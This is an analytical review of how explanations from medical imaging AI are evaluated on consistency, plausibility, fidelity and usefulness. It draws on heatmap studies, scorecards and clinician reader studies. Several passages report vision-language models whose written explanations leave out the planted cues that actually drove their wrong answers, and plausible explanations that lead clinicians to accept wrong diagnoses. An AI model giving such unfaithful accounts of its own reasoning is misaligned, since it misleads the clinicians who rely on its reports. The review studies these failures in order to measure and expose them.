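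A model can disclose more of what influenced its answers while getting more of them wrong. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) showed this with non-medical images in *Beyond What They Say*. They asked Qwen2.5-VL for the colour of a shape and added marks to the image that pointed to a wrong answer. The model chose that answer in 44 of 50 scenes, and in 40 of those 44 its explanation didn't mention the marks. When the researchers also added a misleading written hint, the model chose the wrong answer in 49 scenes, but only 6 of those explanations mentioned neither cue. An evaluator who counted only the explanations that mentioned no cue would have recorded a large improvement. Most of the 49 explanations mentioned the written hint, but only 8 mentioned the marks.

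An evaluation also depends on which text the evaluator reads. Some models write long working notes before their final response. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), which used questions without images, reports that these notes mention a planted cue far more often than the response does. A clinician who sees only the response would usually miss the cue.

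Another approach is to have the model point to its evidence. *Rethinking Visual Attribution* tested this on X-rays where editing had shown which area drove the answer. The areas the models named overlapped the correct area with an average IoU of only 0.02 to 0.08 across three datasets, while simple occlusion maps reached 0.14 to 0.22. Combining the models' answers with MedSAM, the outlining tool, raised the IoU to between 0.08 and 0.38, so poorly drawn boxes probably explain some of the low overlap.

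### Whether the answer follows the reasons

Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested the second link by editing the reasons themselves. They had LLaVA-Med and MedGemma answer questions about scans and X-rays and write out their reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail in that reasoning, such as "enlarged" to "normal", and worked out what answer the new text implied. The researchers gave the edited text back in two ways: as evidence from outside, or as if the model had just written it. They counted how often the model switched to the implied answer:

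| Edited text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Given as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Given as the model's own writing | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Own writing, finding present or absent | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Own writing, left or right side | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the text without changing any facts altered at most 3.3% of the answers, so the models were responding to the content. The way the text was returned greatly affected LLaVA-Med's results, so a fidelity figure of this kind means little without stating that method. The results for left and right rest on only 29 and 38 questions, but they are worrying because confusing the sides can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong one.

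A high score here means the answer depends on the text, but the text may still misdescribe the image. LLaVA-Med's answers followed its edited reasoning in almost three quarters of cases, yet they didn't depend on the image at all for the questions Lotfinia's team asked. The two studies used different questions, so both results can be true.

A complete test would cover both links on the same cases. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a text marker but reports an opacity in the right lung. When the evaluator removes the marker, the model answers "normal" and reports that the lungs are clear. The lungs are the same in both images, so at least one description must be wrong, and neither gives the marker as the reason for the diagnosis. The nail polish case is an example of this kind of failure, but none of these studies measures how often it happens after a shortcut is removed from a medical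 image.

### When a correct explanation misleads

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested whether written explanations help clinicians. The 85 participants were medical students and doctors who could read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with suggestions from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They saw 20 with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a short written explanation, and 20 with both, in random order.

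Averaged over all cases, participants did about equally well in all four conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, they were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. They still liked the text best and the heatmaps least. They also thought the AI was less accurate with heatmaps than with text, although the same model made all the suggestions.

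Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating and gave each combination a name:

| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Less correct explanation | Revealing | Confusing |
| More correct explanation | Misleading | Convincing |

With a misleading text explanation, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than if they had seen no explanation. This can happen when the text describes the image correctly but doesn't support the diagnosis. Suppose the AI wrongly suggests bleeding in the lungs and writes that both lungs have hazy opacities. The doctor sees the opacities, concludes that the AI has read the image well, and becomes more confident in its diagnosis. But pneumonia also causes hazy opacities, and if they appear in 90% of patients with each condition, seeing them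 doesn't favour bleeding over pneumonia.

Jin's team described the same problem for heatmaps, where an explanation helps only if it looks worse when the model is wrong. Making a model's descriptions more accurate can therefore do harm if its diagnoses don't also improve.

A study of 10 readers and 100 chest cases by Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital, published in August 2026, had similar findings. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). The latter ratio would raise a 30% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion to about 42%. In one case, the AI mistook a tumour of the lung lining for a sarcoma and gave a rationale that scored 4 out of 5. Four of five readers accepted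 the diagnosis. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

The readers saw suggestions from two setups. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o worked from the images and was right in 27%. The more accurate setup therefore needed a radiologist to read the images first.

### A more favourable result for step-by-step reasoning

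Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a clear benefit from one kind of text. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases, making 2,020 assessments. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of five possibilities with short justifications), or as step-by-step reasoning:

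| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential (first choice) | 65% | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning also beat the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points.

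Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the steps helped radiologists spot the AI's errors. This fits the comparison with the differential diagnosis but not the one with the bare diagnosis, where radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with or without the steps. Part of the advantage must come from better advice, because GPT-4 got one more case in 20 right when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI was right. It disappeared when the team kept only the cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, though this left fewer cases to compare.

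The study also didn't test step-by-step outputs that paired a correct explanation with a wrong diagnosis, the combination that misled Kayser's participants. In the other two formats, which did include such cases, radiologists followed the wrong diagnosis somewhat less often when the explanation was correct. This is the reverse of Kayser's result, but the percentages come from only a handful of cases. The tasks also differed. Kayser's participants had to check the text against the X-ray, whereas the case description in Spitzer's published example already lists the main findings from the scans, so a radiologist could check much of the AI's reasoning without looking at an image.

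## The case for keeping the four criteria separate

In Kayser's study of chest X-rays, the written explanations that misled doctors most described the image correctly but came with a wrong diagnosis. They were plausible and they did harm, so an average of their scores for plausibility and usefulness would have looked unremarkable. The scorecard in *Evaluating Explainability* avoids such averages by listing each criterion separately. The argument for doing this has four premises:

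1. Each criterion compares the explanation with something different.
2. An explanation can fail on any one criterion and still do well on others.
3. Each kind of failure needs a different repair.
4. A merged score needs weights, and weights let a good result on one criterion make up for a bad result on another.

### What each criterion compares the explanation with

Consistency compares a heatmap with one made from a slightly changed image. Plausibility compares the heatmap with medical knowledge, fidelity compares it with the model, and usefulness compares clinicians' performance with and without it. An evaluator therefore needs altered images for consistency, reference masks for plausibility, access to the model for fidelity, and a group of clinicians for usefulness. For explanations in general, *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) similarly separates five quality criteria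 by their reference points, because an explanation can make sense to a user without being faithful to the model or factually true.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) distinguishes plausibility from fidelity in explainable AI (XAI). For a given heatmap, the plausibility score depends on the experts' outline and the fidelity score depends on the model, so if a radiologist redraws the outline, only the plausibility score changes.

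Plausibility and fidelity scores can correlate over many images. If a model always relies on the lesion, a map that correctly shows the model's evidence will also overlap the lesion, so either score could replace the other. But the evaluator would have to know in advance that the model relies on the lesion, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

### How explanations fail on one criterion at a time

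A heatmap that correctly shows a model relying on a text marker has high fidelity and almost no plausibility. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* calls it unfair to mark such a map down for low plausibility, since the fault lies with the model.

A model could also rely on the marker while its heatmap highlights a cloudy area in the lung. A radiologist would approve of this map, but it is wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe how this can happen with text. A separate program trained on explanations that people wrote learns to write what a person would write, whatever the model did. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A convincing explanation that misdescribes the model may then be the worst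 possible outcome. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues give the same warning for biomedicine in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*.

An explanation can also be consistent, plausible and faithful without being useful. For example, a stable and accurate heatmap may only mark a tumour that the radiologist has already seen.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe another way a faithful explanation can be useless. They studied text classifiers with two parts, a selector that highlights some of the words and a predictor that classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually accept the highlighted words as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives no other input. But the selector may already have classified the text and encoded the result in its choice of words, for example by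 highlighting the beginning of a positive review and the end of a negative one.

To test whether this was possible, they trained another network to guess the classifier's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, it guessed correctly 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another, compared with 50% by chance. This doesn't prove that the predictors used the pattern, but a highlight could meet the usual definition of faithfulness even if they did.

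In the reverse case, a box helps the radiologist but has nothing to do with the diagnosis. A hospital could run a second network, trained to find lesions, and draw its box beside the first network's answer. Arun and colleagues found in 2020 that such networks located disease better than heatmaps did, and recommended the networks to anyone who mainly wants a location. They scored each map by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. For pneumothorax, the best heatmap scored 0.224 and a network trained on outlines scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the scores were 0.519 and 0.596. The second network's box has no fidelity score with respect to the first network because it doesn't explain that network, so a merged score couldn't be calculated.

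Consistency can also fail by itself. Suppose a patient has a cloudy area in each lung, and the model's score is the higher of two numbers, 0.80 for the left lung and 0.79 for the right. A gradient map highlights only the left lung, because small changes to the right lung don't affect the score. If faint noise raises the right lung's number to 0.81, the map highlights only the right lung. The score has hardly changed, and both maps are plausible and faithful to the model, but they don't overlap.

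### Training a network to give consistent heatmaps

Those cases are mostly invented, so they show only that an explanation can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Akter and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using two versions of a brain tumour network. They trained one only to classify tumours and the other with an additional objective, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which pushes the network towards consistent heatmaps.

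During training, the software crops and flips each image $x_i$ at random, a change written $T_i$. Equivariance requires the Grad-CAM map of the changed image, $E(T_i(x_i))$, to match the map of the original with the same change applied, $T_i(E(x_i))$. The map of the original should also differ from the maps of other images in the batch, so the penalty for each image is:

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(E(x_i)),\, E(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(E(x_i)),\, E(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\right)}$$

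Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for maps that don't overlap. The constant $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how much differences in similarity count. The sum runs over every image in the batch, including image $i$ itself.

Suppose a batch has three images, and the map of the original has a similarity of 0.9 to its own changed version and 0.3 to each of the other two. The fraction is $e^{1.8}/(e^{1.8} + 2e^{0.6})$, or about 0.62, and the penalty is 0.47. If the similarity to its own changed version were only 0.5, the penalty would be 0.85. A network that produced the same heatmap for every image would not score well, because every similarity would be 1 and the penalty would be log 3, or 1.10.

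The team added a quarter of this penalty to the usual penalty for wrong classifications. The training used no tumour outlines. Averaged over five splits of the patients, the results were:

| Measure | Criterion | Standard training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest pixel inside the tumour | Plausibility | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of heat inside the tumour | Plausibility | 11.17% | 18.01% |
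| Insertion area (higher is better) | Fidelity | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | Fidelity | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | Fidelity | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Plausibility rose for all three types of tumour, but the fidelity tests gave conflicting results. The new training did better on insertion, the old training did better on deletion, and there was no difference on IROF, a deletion test that removes irregular regions of the image instead of single pixels. The results also conflict within a single type of tumour, meningiomas, for which CGC improved the deletion area from 0.69 to 0.41 but worsened the insertion area from 0.96 to 0.90.

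The results do not establish that fidelity stayed the same. The overall differences in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between the five splits, and the team used only one random seed. The two versions are also different networks, so one may lose confidence faster than the other regardless of what the evaluator removes. A random-removal baseline for each network would have helped to separate this effect from the quality of the heatmaps. Plausibility may therefore have increased because the new network relies more on the tumour, or its heatmaps may have moved without any change in what the network relies on.

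Akter and colleagues never measured consistency, which the extra training was meant to improve. They show a few maps of flipped images and say that these don't amount to a measurement. Better overlap with tumours is a poor substitute for measuring consistency, because the random crops could be as small as 8% of the image and may leave out the tumour. Reported separately, their results would be higher plausibility, unclear fidelity and no measurement of consistency. They advise researchers to report such disagreement instead of drawing one favourable conclusion.

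An older chest X-ray study by Arun and colleagues found the same split. As a baseline for overlap, they averaged the reference masks of all the training and validation images into one fixed map and used it for every patient. Of the eight explanation methods, only XRAI located the disease better than this map, and it had failed the scrambling test. Grad-CAM passed the scrambling test but did not beat the fixed map, and no method passed both tests on either dataset. The scrambling result is weaker evidence than the overlap result because it depends on a debatable pass mark.

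### Different failures need different repairs

A developer who knows which criterion failed also has a good idea of where to look for the fault:

| Result | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Low consistency, steady model | Explanation method | Average the maps over noisy copies, or change the method |
| Low fidelity | Explanation method | Replace it and repeat the fidelity tests |
| Low plausibility, high fidelity | Model or training data | Remove the shortcut from the data and retrain |
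| Low usefulness, other criteria high | Display, or choice of task | Show something the clinician doesn't already know, or drop the explanation |

These are starting points. In the example with two lungs, the instability comes from the model, and smoothing the heatmap would only hide it.

A developer can't tell from a merged score of 0.6 which repair to make, and the wrong one can do harm. Suppose the score is low because the heatmaps highlight a text marker that the model actually uses. If the developer tries other explanation methods until the heatmaps highlight the lungs, plausibility rises and the total may rise with it, but the model still relies on the marker and the heatmaps no longer show this. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites a related experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, in which misleading explanations increased 47 law students' trust in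 an unfair model for bail decisions.

### Two methods with the same average

Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction*, provide figures that show what merging does. Their network used PET and CT scans to predict how long patients would live without their cancer returning. They made heatmaps for 163 test patients with 13 explanation methods and scored the maps on 24 metrics. For each metric they ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 13, and then averaged the ranks within each criterion. These are the results for two methods, with a simple average added in the last column:

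| Method | Fidelity | Consistency | Plausibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 8.4 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.7 | 10.4 | 2.2 | 5.77 |

Plain gradients had the worst average rank for fidelity of all 13 methods and Integrated Gradients had the worst for consistency, but the two methods have the same simple average across the criteria.

Any other weighting would favour one of them. Suppose consistency has weight $w$, and fidelity and plausibility share the rest equally. The score for plain gradients minus the score for Integrated Gradients is then:

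$$\frac{1-w}{2}(3.7 + 2.5) - 6.2w = 3.1 - 9.3w$$

Lower ranks are better, so Integrated Gradients wins when this is positive, which happens when $w$ is below 1/3. It wins by 1.24 ranks at $w = 0.2$ and loses by 1.55 at $w = 0.5$. The data don't determine the right value of $w$.

An evaluator can't avoid the problem by averaging all the metrics without choosing weights. Ma and colleagues used ten metrics for fidelity, five for consistency and six for plausibility. The average over these 21 metrics is 6.34 for plain gradients and 5.34 for Integrated Gradients, so Integrated Gradients now wins clearly. It wins because researchers have invented more metrics for fidelity than for consistency. (The other three metrics measured complexity, meaning how concentrated the heat is.)

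In a combined score, the weight on plausibility may even have the wrong sign for some users. A developer checking whether a model relies on shortcuts wants the maps to look implausible if it does. A score that rewards plausibility would steer that developer away from the method that reveals the problem.

Averages can also hide disagreement within one criterion. For Integrated Gradients, the ten fidelity ranks had a standard deviation of 4.1, compared with about 3.7 for ranks drawn at random from 1 to 13, so there was very little agreement among the metrics on this method's rank. Ranks also don't measure absolute quality, since the best of 13 bad methods still ranks first.

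### Methods that do well on several criteria

Ma and colleagues draw a more positive conclusion. They prefer methods that rank high on both fidelity and plausibility, and they recommend Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which both compare the image with a baseline. If good methods tend to do well on several criteria, separate scores might seem unnecessary.

The plausibility result needs some caution because the team used the same tumour outline in the input image and as the reference mask. They averaged the outline into the input along with the PET and CT scans, which would tend to make the tumour brighter. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients tends to put more heat on bright areas, even if the network makes little use of them.

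There are still good reasons to expect some link between criteria. Yeh and colleagues proved that if a heatmap is much more sensitive than the model to slight changes in the image, its worst infidelity across those changes can't be small. Reducing the excess sensitivity can therefore improve fidelity. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones.

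Such a link makes consistency useful for screening, but not a substitute for fidelity. A map that always highlights the centre of the image is perfectly consistent, even if the model doesn't rely on the centre. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* cites work in which smoothing reduced the fidelity of gradient maps. If a method does well on every criterion, separate scores will show that and add only a few lines to the scorecard.

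### A buyer who needs one answer

A hospital deciding whether to buy a system has to reach one decision from four results. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) make the best case for using weights in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*. They point out that fidelity, consistency, smoothness and simplicity conflict unless the model is linear, so every explanation method already trades one against another, usually without the user's knowledge. They propose letting the user set the weights and then calculating the explanation that best fits them.

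Suppose an image has a single pixel, and the gradient is 1 for one image and 3 for a very similar one. Tadesse and colleagues measure fidelity in this setting by how closely the explanation matches the gradient, so perfect fidelity requires scores of 1 and 3. Perfect consistency requires two equal scores. With a weight $\lambda$ on consistency, the method looks for the scores $e_1$ and $e_2$ that minimise:

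$$(e_1 - 1)^2 + (e_2 - 3)^2 + \lambda(e_1 - e_2)^2$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, the scores are 1 and 3. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, they are 1.5 and 2.5, and as $\lambda$ grows, both approach 2.

Open weights are clearly better than hidden ones, and they make sense when one person needs an explanation for a known task. But Tadesse and colleagues cite evidence that the best balance depends on the task. People who audited a model for rule breaches did better with high-fidelity explanations, while people who had to predict its behaviour in new cases did better with consistent ones. A manufacturer that publishes one score chooses one balance for every buyer. If it publishes the separate results, each hospital can apply its own weights, or set a minimum for each criterion so that a high score on one can't make up for an unacceptable score on another.

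### Usefulness as the only goal

One could also object that an explanation exists to help its user, so a good reader study makes the other tests redundant. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) comes close to this view. It states that an explanation's ultimate goal is to be useful to its user and treats the other criteria as steps toward usefulness. In its scheme, an explanation has to be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful.

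In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg give a hypothetical counterexample, a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to reject answers with odd-looking highlights, so they perform better even though the highlights never show what the classifier relied on. A medical version would highlight the lungs when the diagnosis was right and a corner of the image when it was wrong.

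Such a system would be valuable, but only because something in it can already detect the model's errors, and a simple warning light would work just as well. A developer who trusted its maps would look for faults in the wrong places. The pattern might also fail to hold after an update or at another hospital, and no one could predict this from the original reader study.

A heatmap can also be worth having when it doesn't help clinicians. The heatmaps of Jabbour's biased models would look nearly worthless if judged only by their usefulness to clinicians, but they could have shown a developer what to fix.

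People can understand an explanation without finding it plausible. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* gives the example of a model that tells bees from flies by looking at the flowers around them. A heatmap that highlights some flowers is puzzling by itself. If the explanation also states that the model used the flowers as evidence, anyone can understand it, although no biologist would accept flowers as a feature of bees.

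The objection is partly right. If a hospital only wants more correct diagnoses, and a sound reader study shows that boxes from a separate lesion detector lead to them, the hospital has no reason to refuse the boxes just because they don't show how the first model works. The manufacturer should then present each box as a second finding, not as an explanation of the diagnosis.

### Plausibility and persuasion

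Jacovi and Goldberg object to plausibility as a goal. People sometimes explain their decisions to persuade, but someone who uses a model wants to understand its decision, including when it is wrong. Optimising for plausibility makes the model's mistakes more convincing, so Jacovi and Goldberg treat it as an ethical issue.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* goes further and recommends against using plausibility at all to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. That would be a large change in practice. The paper cites the systematic review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), which found that 68 of 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation measured plausibility, more than measured any of the other 11 criteria in the review.

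The paper backs its recommendation with a theorem. Suppose doctors accept the AI's answer with a probability that depends only on how plausible the explanation is, and plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right. Then doctor and AI together can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone. If $q$ is the share of answers that the doctor accepts, their joint accuracy is:

$$A_{\text{team}} = q\,A_{\text{AI}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{doctor}}$$

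The team's accuracy is a weighted average of the AI's and the doctor's, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a doctor who is right 80% of the time and a $q$ of 0.7, the team reaches 87%, which is worse than the AI alone.

The result changes if explanations are more plausible when the AI is right. Suppose the doctor accepts 95% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and is still right 80% of the time after rejecting an answer. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI gets 900 right. The doctor accepts 855 of those answers and 40 wrong ones, then gets 84 of the remaining 105 cases right. The team's accuracy is 93.9%, better than either alone.

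Real doctors also judge the image for themselves, and may reject the AI's answer mainly when their own judgment is better. A doctor and an AI together can therefore be more accurate than either alone, even if the heatmaps are uninformative. The theorem shows only that plausible explanations won't produce this benefit by themselves.

The argument against measuring plausibility is strong when evaluators add it to a total score, because every increase then counts as an improvement. It is much weaker when they report plausibility separately for right and wrong predictions. The paper accepts plausibility as an intermediate step if evaluators check how well it tracks something that matters, such as the quality of the decision. Doctors also use plausibility to check the AI's decisions, as Jin and colleagues point out, though this works only if the explanation is faithful. Without a plausibility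 result, a hospital might learn that heatmaps accurately show what a model relies on, but not that the model is relying on text markers.

### Reporting fidelity when the tests are weak

The usual complaint about fidelity is that it is the right thing to measure but nobody can measure it well. Researchers can't observe a network's reasoning directly, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions and may lead to different conclusions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls fidelity an open validation problem for this reason. On medical images, Poolpol and colleagues found that results depend on how the evaluator removes parts of the scan, and Ma and colleagues found little agreement among the ten fidelity metrics they used.

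Leaving fidelity out would be worse, because that gives it a weight of zero. The model that relies on text markers but has heatmaps highlighting the lungs would then get no poor scores.

Merging the scores doesn't solve the problem either, because the uncertainty about fidelity carries over into the total, where readers can't see it. If the fidelity rank of Integrated Gradients changed by one standard deviation (4.1), its simple average would move by about 1.4, enough to put it either ahead of or behind plain gradients.

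Jacovi and Goldberg suggest lowering the standard of proof. They doubt that anyone will ever find a perfectly faithful explanation, since every explanation simplifies the model, and they propose grading fidelity for particular models, tasks or types of input. For example, a claim about Grad-CAM on the breast MRI network could list the ways of removing patches for which it held. Such a claim is limited, but readers can check it and see what it depends on. The other criteria have weak measurements too. The neurosurgeons who rated heatmaps of brain tumours, for instance, often disagreed with one another. Excluding every uncertain measurement would leave very little on the scorecard.

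## Order, thresholds and reporting

In the first part of the scorecard from *Evaluating Explainability*, the developer describes the explanation method, including how it works, which software version produced the results, and who will use it, for which task and with which model. The developer also lists the method's assumptions and known failures, gives advice on using it, and describes the validation study. The second part reports results on the four criteria.

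Readers need the description to interpret the results. A classifier's heatmap shows which regions contributed to one answer. A model that outlines tumours makes a separate decision about every pixel, and its heatmap has to explain all of those decisions. The same overlap score therefore means different things for the two models.

Lago and colleagues recommend testing consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and usefulness last. The first three tests can use existing images, but a usefulness test takes up clinicians' time. The preprint of *Evaluating Explainability* notes that explanations that do badly on the first three criteria don't need to go on to a reader study. This order is not US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) policy, so manufacturers don't have to follow it.

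The saving matters because few researchers involve clinicians. In a 2022 review of 102 papers that explained models for medical images, Jin and colleagues found that only 5% evaluated the explanations both by computer and with physicians.

### How Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM work

Lago et al. demonstrated the framework by comparing Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM. Like Grad-CAM, both methods weight each feature map and add the maps together, but they calculate the weights differently.

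Ablation CAM switches off one feature map at a time and measures how much of the class score disappears:

$$w_k^c = \frac{y^c - y_k^c}{y^c}$$

Here $y^c$ is the normal score for class $c$, and $y_k^c$ is the score after setting every value in map $k$ to zero. The toy network in the Grad-CAM example had two feature maps. Map 1 had 3 and 2 in its top row, and map 2 had 2 at top right and 4 at bottom right. Suppose the class score is 4, falls to 1 without map 1, and rises to 5 without map 2. The weights are then 0.75 and −0.25. The heatmap has 2.25 at top left and 1 at top right, and the negative value at bottom right becomes 0.

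Eigen CAM doesn't use the class score. It looks for the combination of feature maps with the most total activity, known as their first principal component:

$$L = \sum_k v_k A^k, \qquad v \text{ maximises } \sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k v_k A_{ij}^k\right)^2$$

The squares of the weights $v_k$ must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always score better. For the toy network, the best weights are about 0.41 and 0.91. The resulting heatmap has values of 1.2 at top left, 2.6 at top right and 3.6 at bottom right. Its hottest cell is the one Ablation CAM left dark because the pattern there counted against the class.

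An Eigen CAM map shows what a layer responds to most strongly, whether or not that response affected the model's answer. Scrambling the layers above the chosen one can't change the map, because the calculation doesn't use them.

### The trial on synthetic mammograms

Lago and colleagues took their 150 test images from M-SYNTH, a collection of computer-generated mammograms. Half of the images had a lesion. The model was a Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes boxes around possible lesions and scores each one.

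The detector was trained on fatty breasts containing lesions with a radius of 7 mm. It reached an AUROC of 1 on fatty breasts and did worse as the tissue became denser. The test used lesions with a radius of 5 mm, about half the area of the training lesions, so that the detector's performance would vary.

With synthetic images, the researchers could produce the same breast at several radiation doses, which would be unethical with patients. They could also create the same image with and without the lesion. These were the results:

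| Criterion | Change or comparison | Eigen CAM | Ablation CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Different doses and rotations | Heatmaps varied while accuracy stayed stable | Heatmaps varied while accuracy stayed stable |
| Plausibility | Overlap with the lesion | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Fidelity | Scrambled layers | Heatmaps changed, but the similarity measures disagreed more | Heatmaps changed |
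| Fidelity | Hottest region masked | Heatmaps changed and accuracy held up | Heatmaps changed and accuracy fell |
| Usefulness | None | Not tested | Not tested |

Lago and colleagues conclude that Ablation CAM has higher plausibility and fidelity, but they don't call either method more consistent.

The 50-degree rotation in the consistency test is too large to count as a small change. The team turned the heatmaps back before comparing them, but a detector may process a steeply tilted breast differently even if it still finds the lesion. Stable accuracy doesn't rule this out, because a box's score can fall a long way before the detection counts as a miss. The results for small angles and realistic doses are the ones relevant to a clinic.

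Part of the fidelity evidence does not depend on the heatmaps. Scrambling the detector's layers lowers its accuracy by the same amount whichever method produces the heatmap. Lago and colleagues notice that this accuracy loss, taken alone, would make both methods look faithful. They therefore consider it together with the change in the heatmap, but leaving out the accuracy loss would be simpler.

The masking test depends on the heatmap, since each method's heatmap determines which region to hide. However, Ablation CAM's hottest region was more often on the lesion, and a detector can't find a covered lesion. Masking a box copied from the reference mask would also have lowered the accuracy. The plausibility and fidelity results may therefore both reflect how often Ablation CAM highlighted the lesions, so they aren't two independent findings in its favour.

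Masking random regions of the same size would have shown how much accuracy falls from masking alone. The synthetic images would also allow a better test, in which the researchers remove only the lesion and leave the rest of the breast unchanged.

Lago and colleagues use two mammograms to illustrate low and high fidelity. The prediction stayed the same after masking in both, so a deletion test would count against both heatmaps.

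The trial demonstrates how to fill in most of a scorecard. It is a poor basis for choosing Ablation CAM for a real device because it used only one detector and two methods and involved no clinicians.

### When the order changes the outcome

If every criterion has a fixed pass mark and an explanation must pass all four, the order of the tests does not affect which explanations pass. But if testing stops at the first failure, the order determines which results the developer never sees.

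When a heatmap correctly highlights the text marker that the pneumonia model uses for its diagnosis, it will fail on plausibility whichever test comes first, but the order affects what the developer learns. If plausibility is tested first, testing stops there and the developer may blame the explanation method. If fidelity is tested first, the heatmap passes before failing on plausibility, so the developer knows that the fault lies in the model's use of the marker as a shortcut.

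The order can also decide which method wins if the developer keeps the best few at each stage. The head and neck cancer study by Ma and colleagues ranked 13 methods on fidelity, consistency and plausibility, so its average ranks can show what would happen. Suppose a developer keeps six methods after the first test, three after the second and one after the third:

| Stage | Consistency, plausibility, fidelity | Fidelity, plausibility, consistency |
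|---|---|---|
| Best six | Expected Gradients, plain gradients, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT SHAP, Grad-CAM++, Occlusion | Score-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM++, Kernel SHAP |
| Best three | Plain gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT SHAP | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Guided Backprop |
| Winner | DeepLIFT SHAP | Guided Backprop |

When the tests follow the recommended order, the three methods that reach the fidelity test are the three that ranked worst on it of the 13. Integrated Gradients, which ranked best on plausibility and joint second on fidelity, is eliminated in the first round because it ranked last on consistency.

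Testing fidelity first doesn't produce a safe choice either, since Guided Backprop failed the original scrambling test. Part of the problem is that ranking the methods means dropping some even when their results are close. Fixed pass marks avoid this, but a developer who has to choose between candidates should look at all three results before dropping any.

### The case for each order

It makes sense to test usefulness last because it takes the most work, but whether plausibility or fidelity should come first depends on how long each test takes. Suppose radiologists need ten days to outline the lesions for a plausibility test, a fidelity test takes two days of computing, and half of all explanations fail each test. Testing plausibility first takes 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 days on average, and testing fidelity first takes 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. If the outlines already exist, plausibility becomes the quicker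 test. In the cancer study, the fidelity and consistency metrics took the longest to compute, because most of them run the model many times for each patient.

Lago and colleagues give a different reason for putting plausibility before fidelity. They argue that an explanation that doesn't fit a human view of the disease may offer little insight, however closely it reflects the model. They wrote the framework for clinicians who use a finished device, and the argument is partly convincing for those users. If a heatmap highlights a corner of the X-ray, either the model or the explanation is faulty, and the clinician shouldn't have to work out which.

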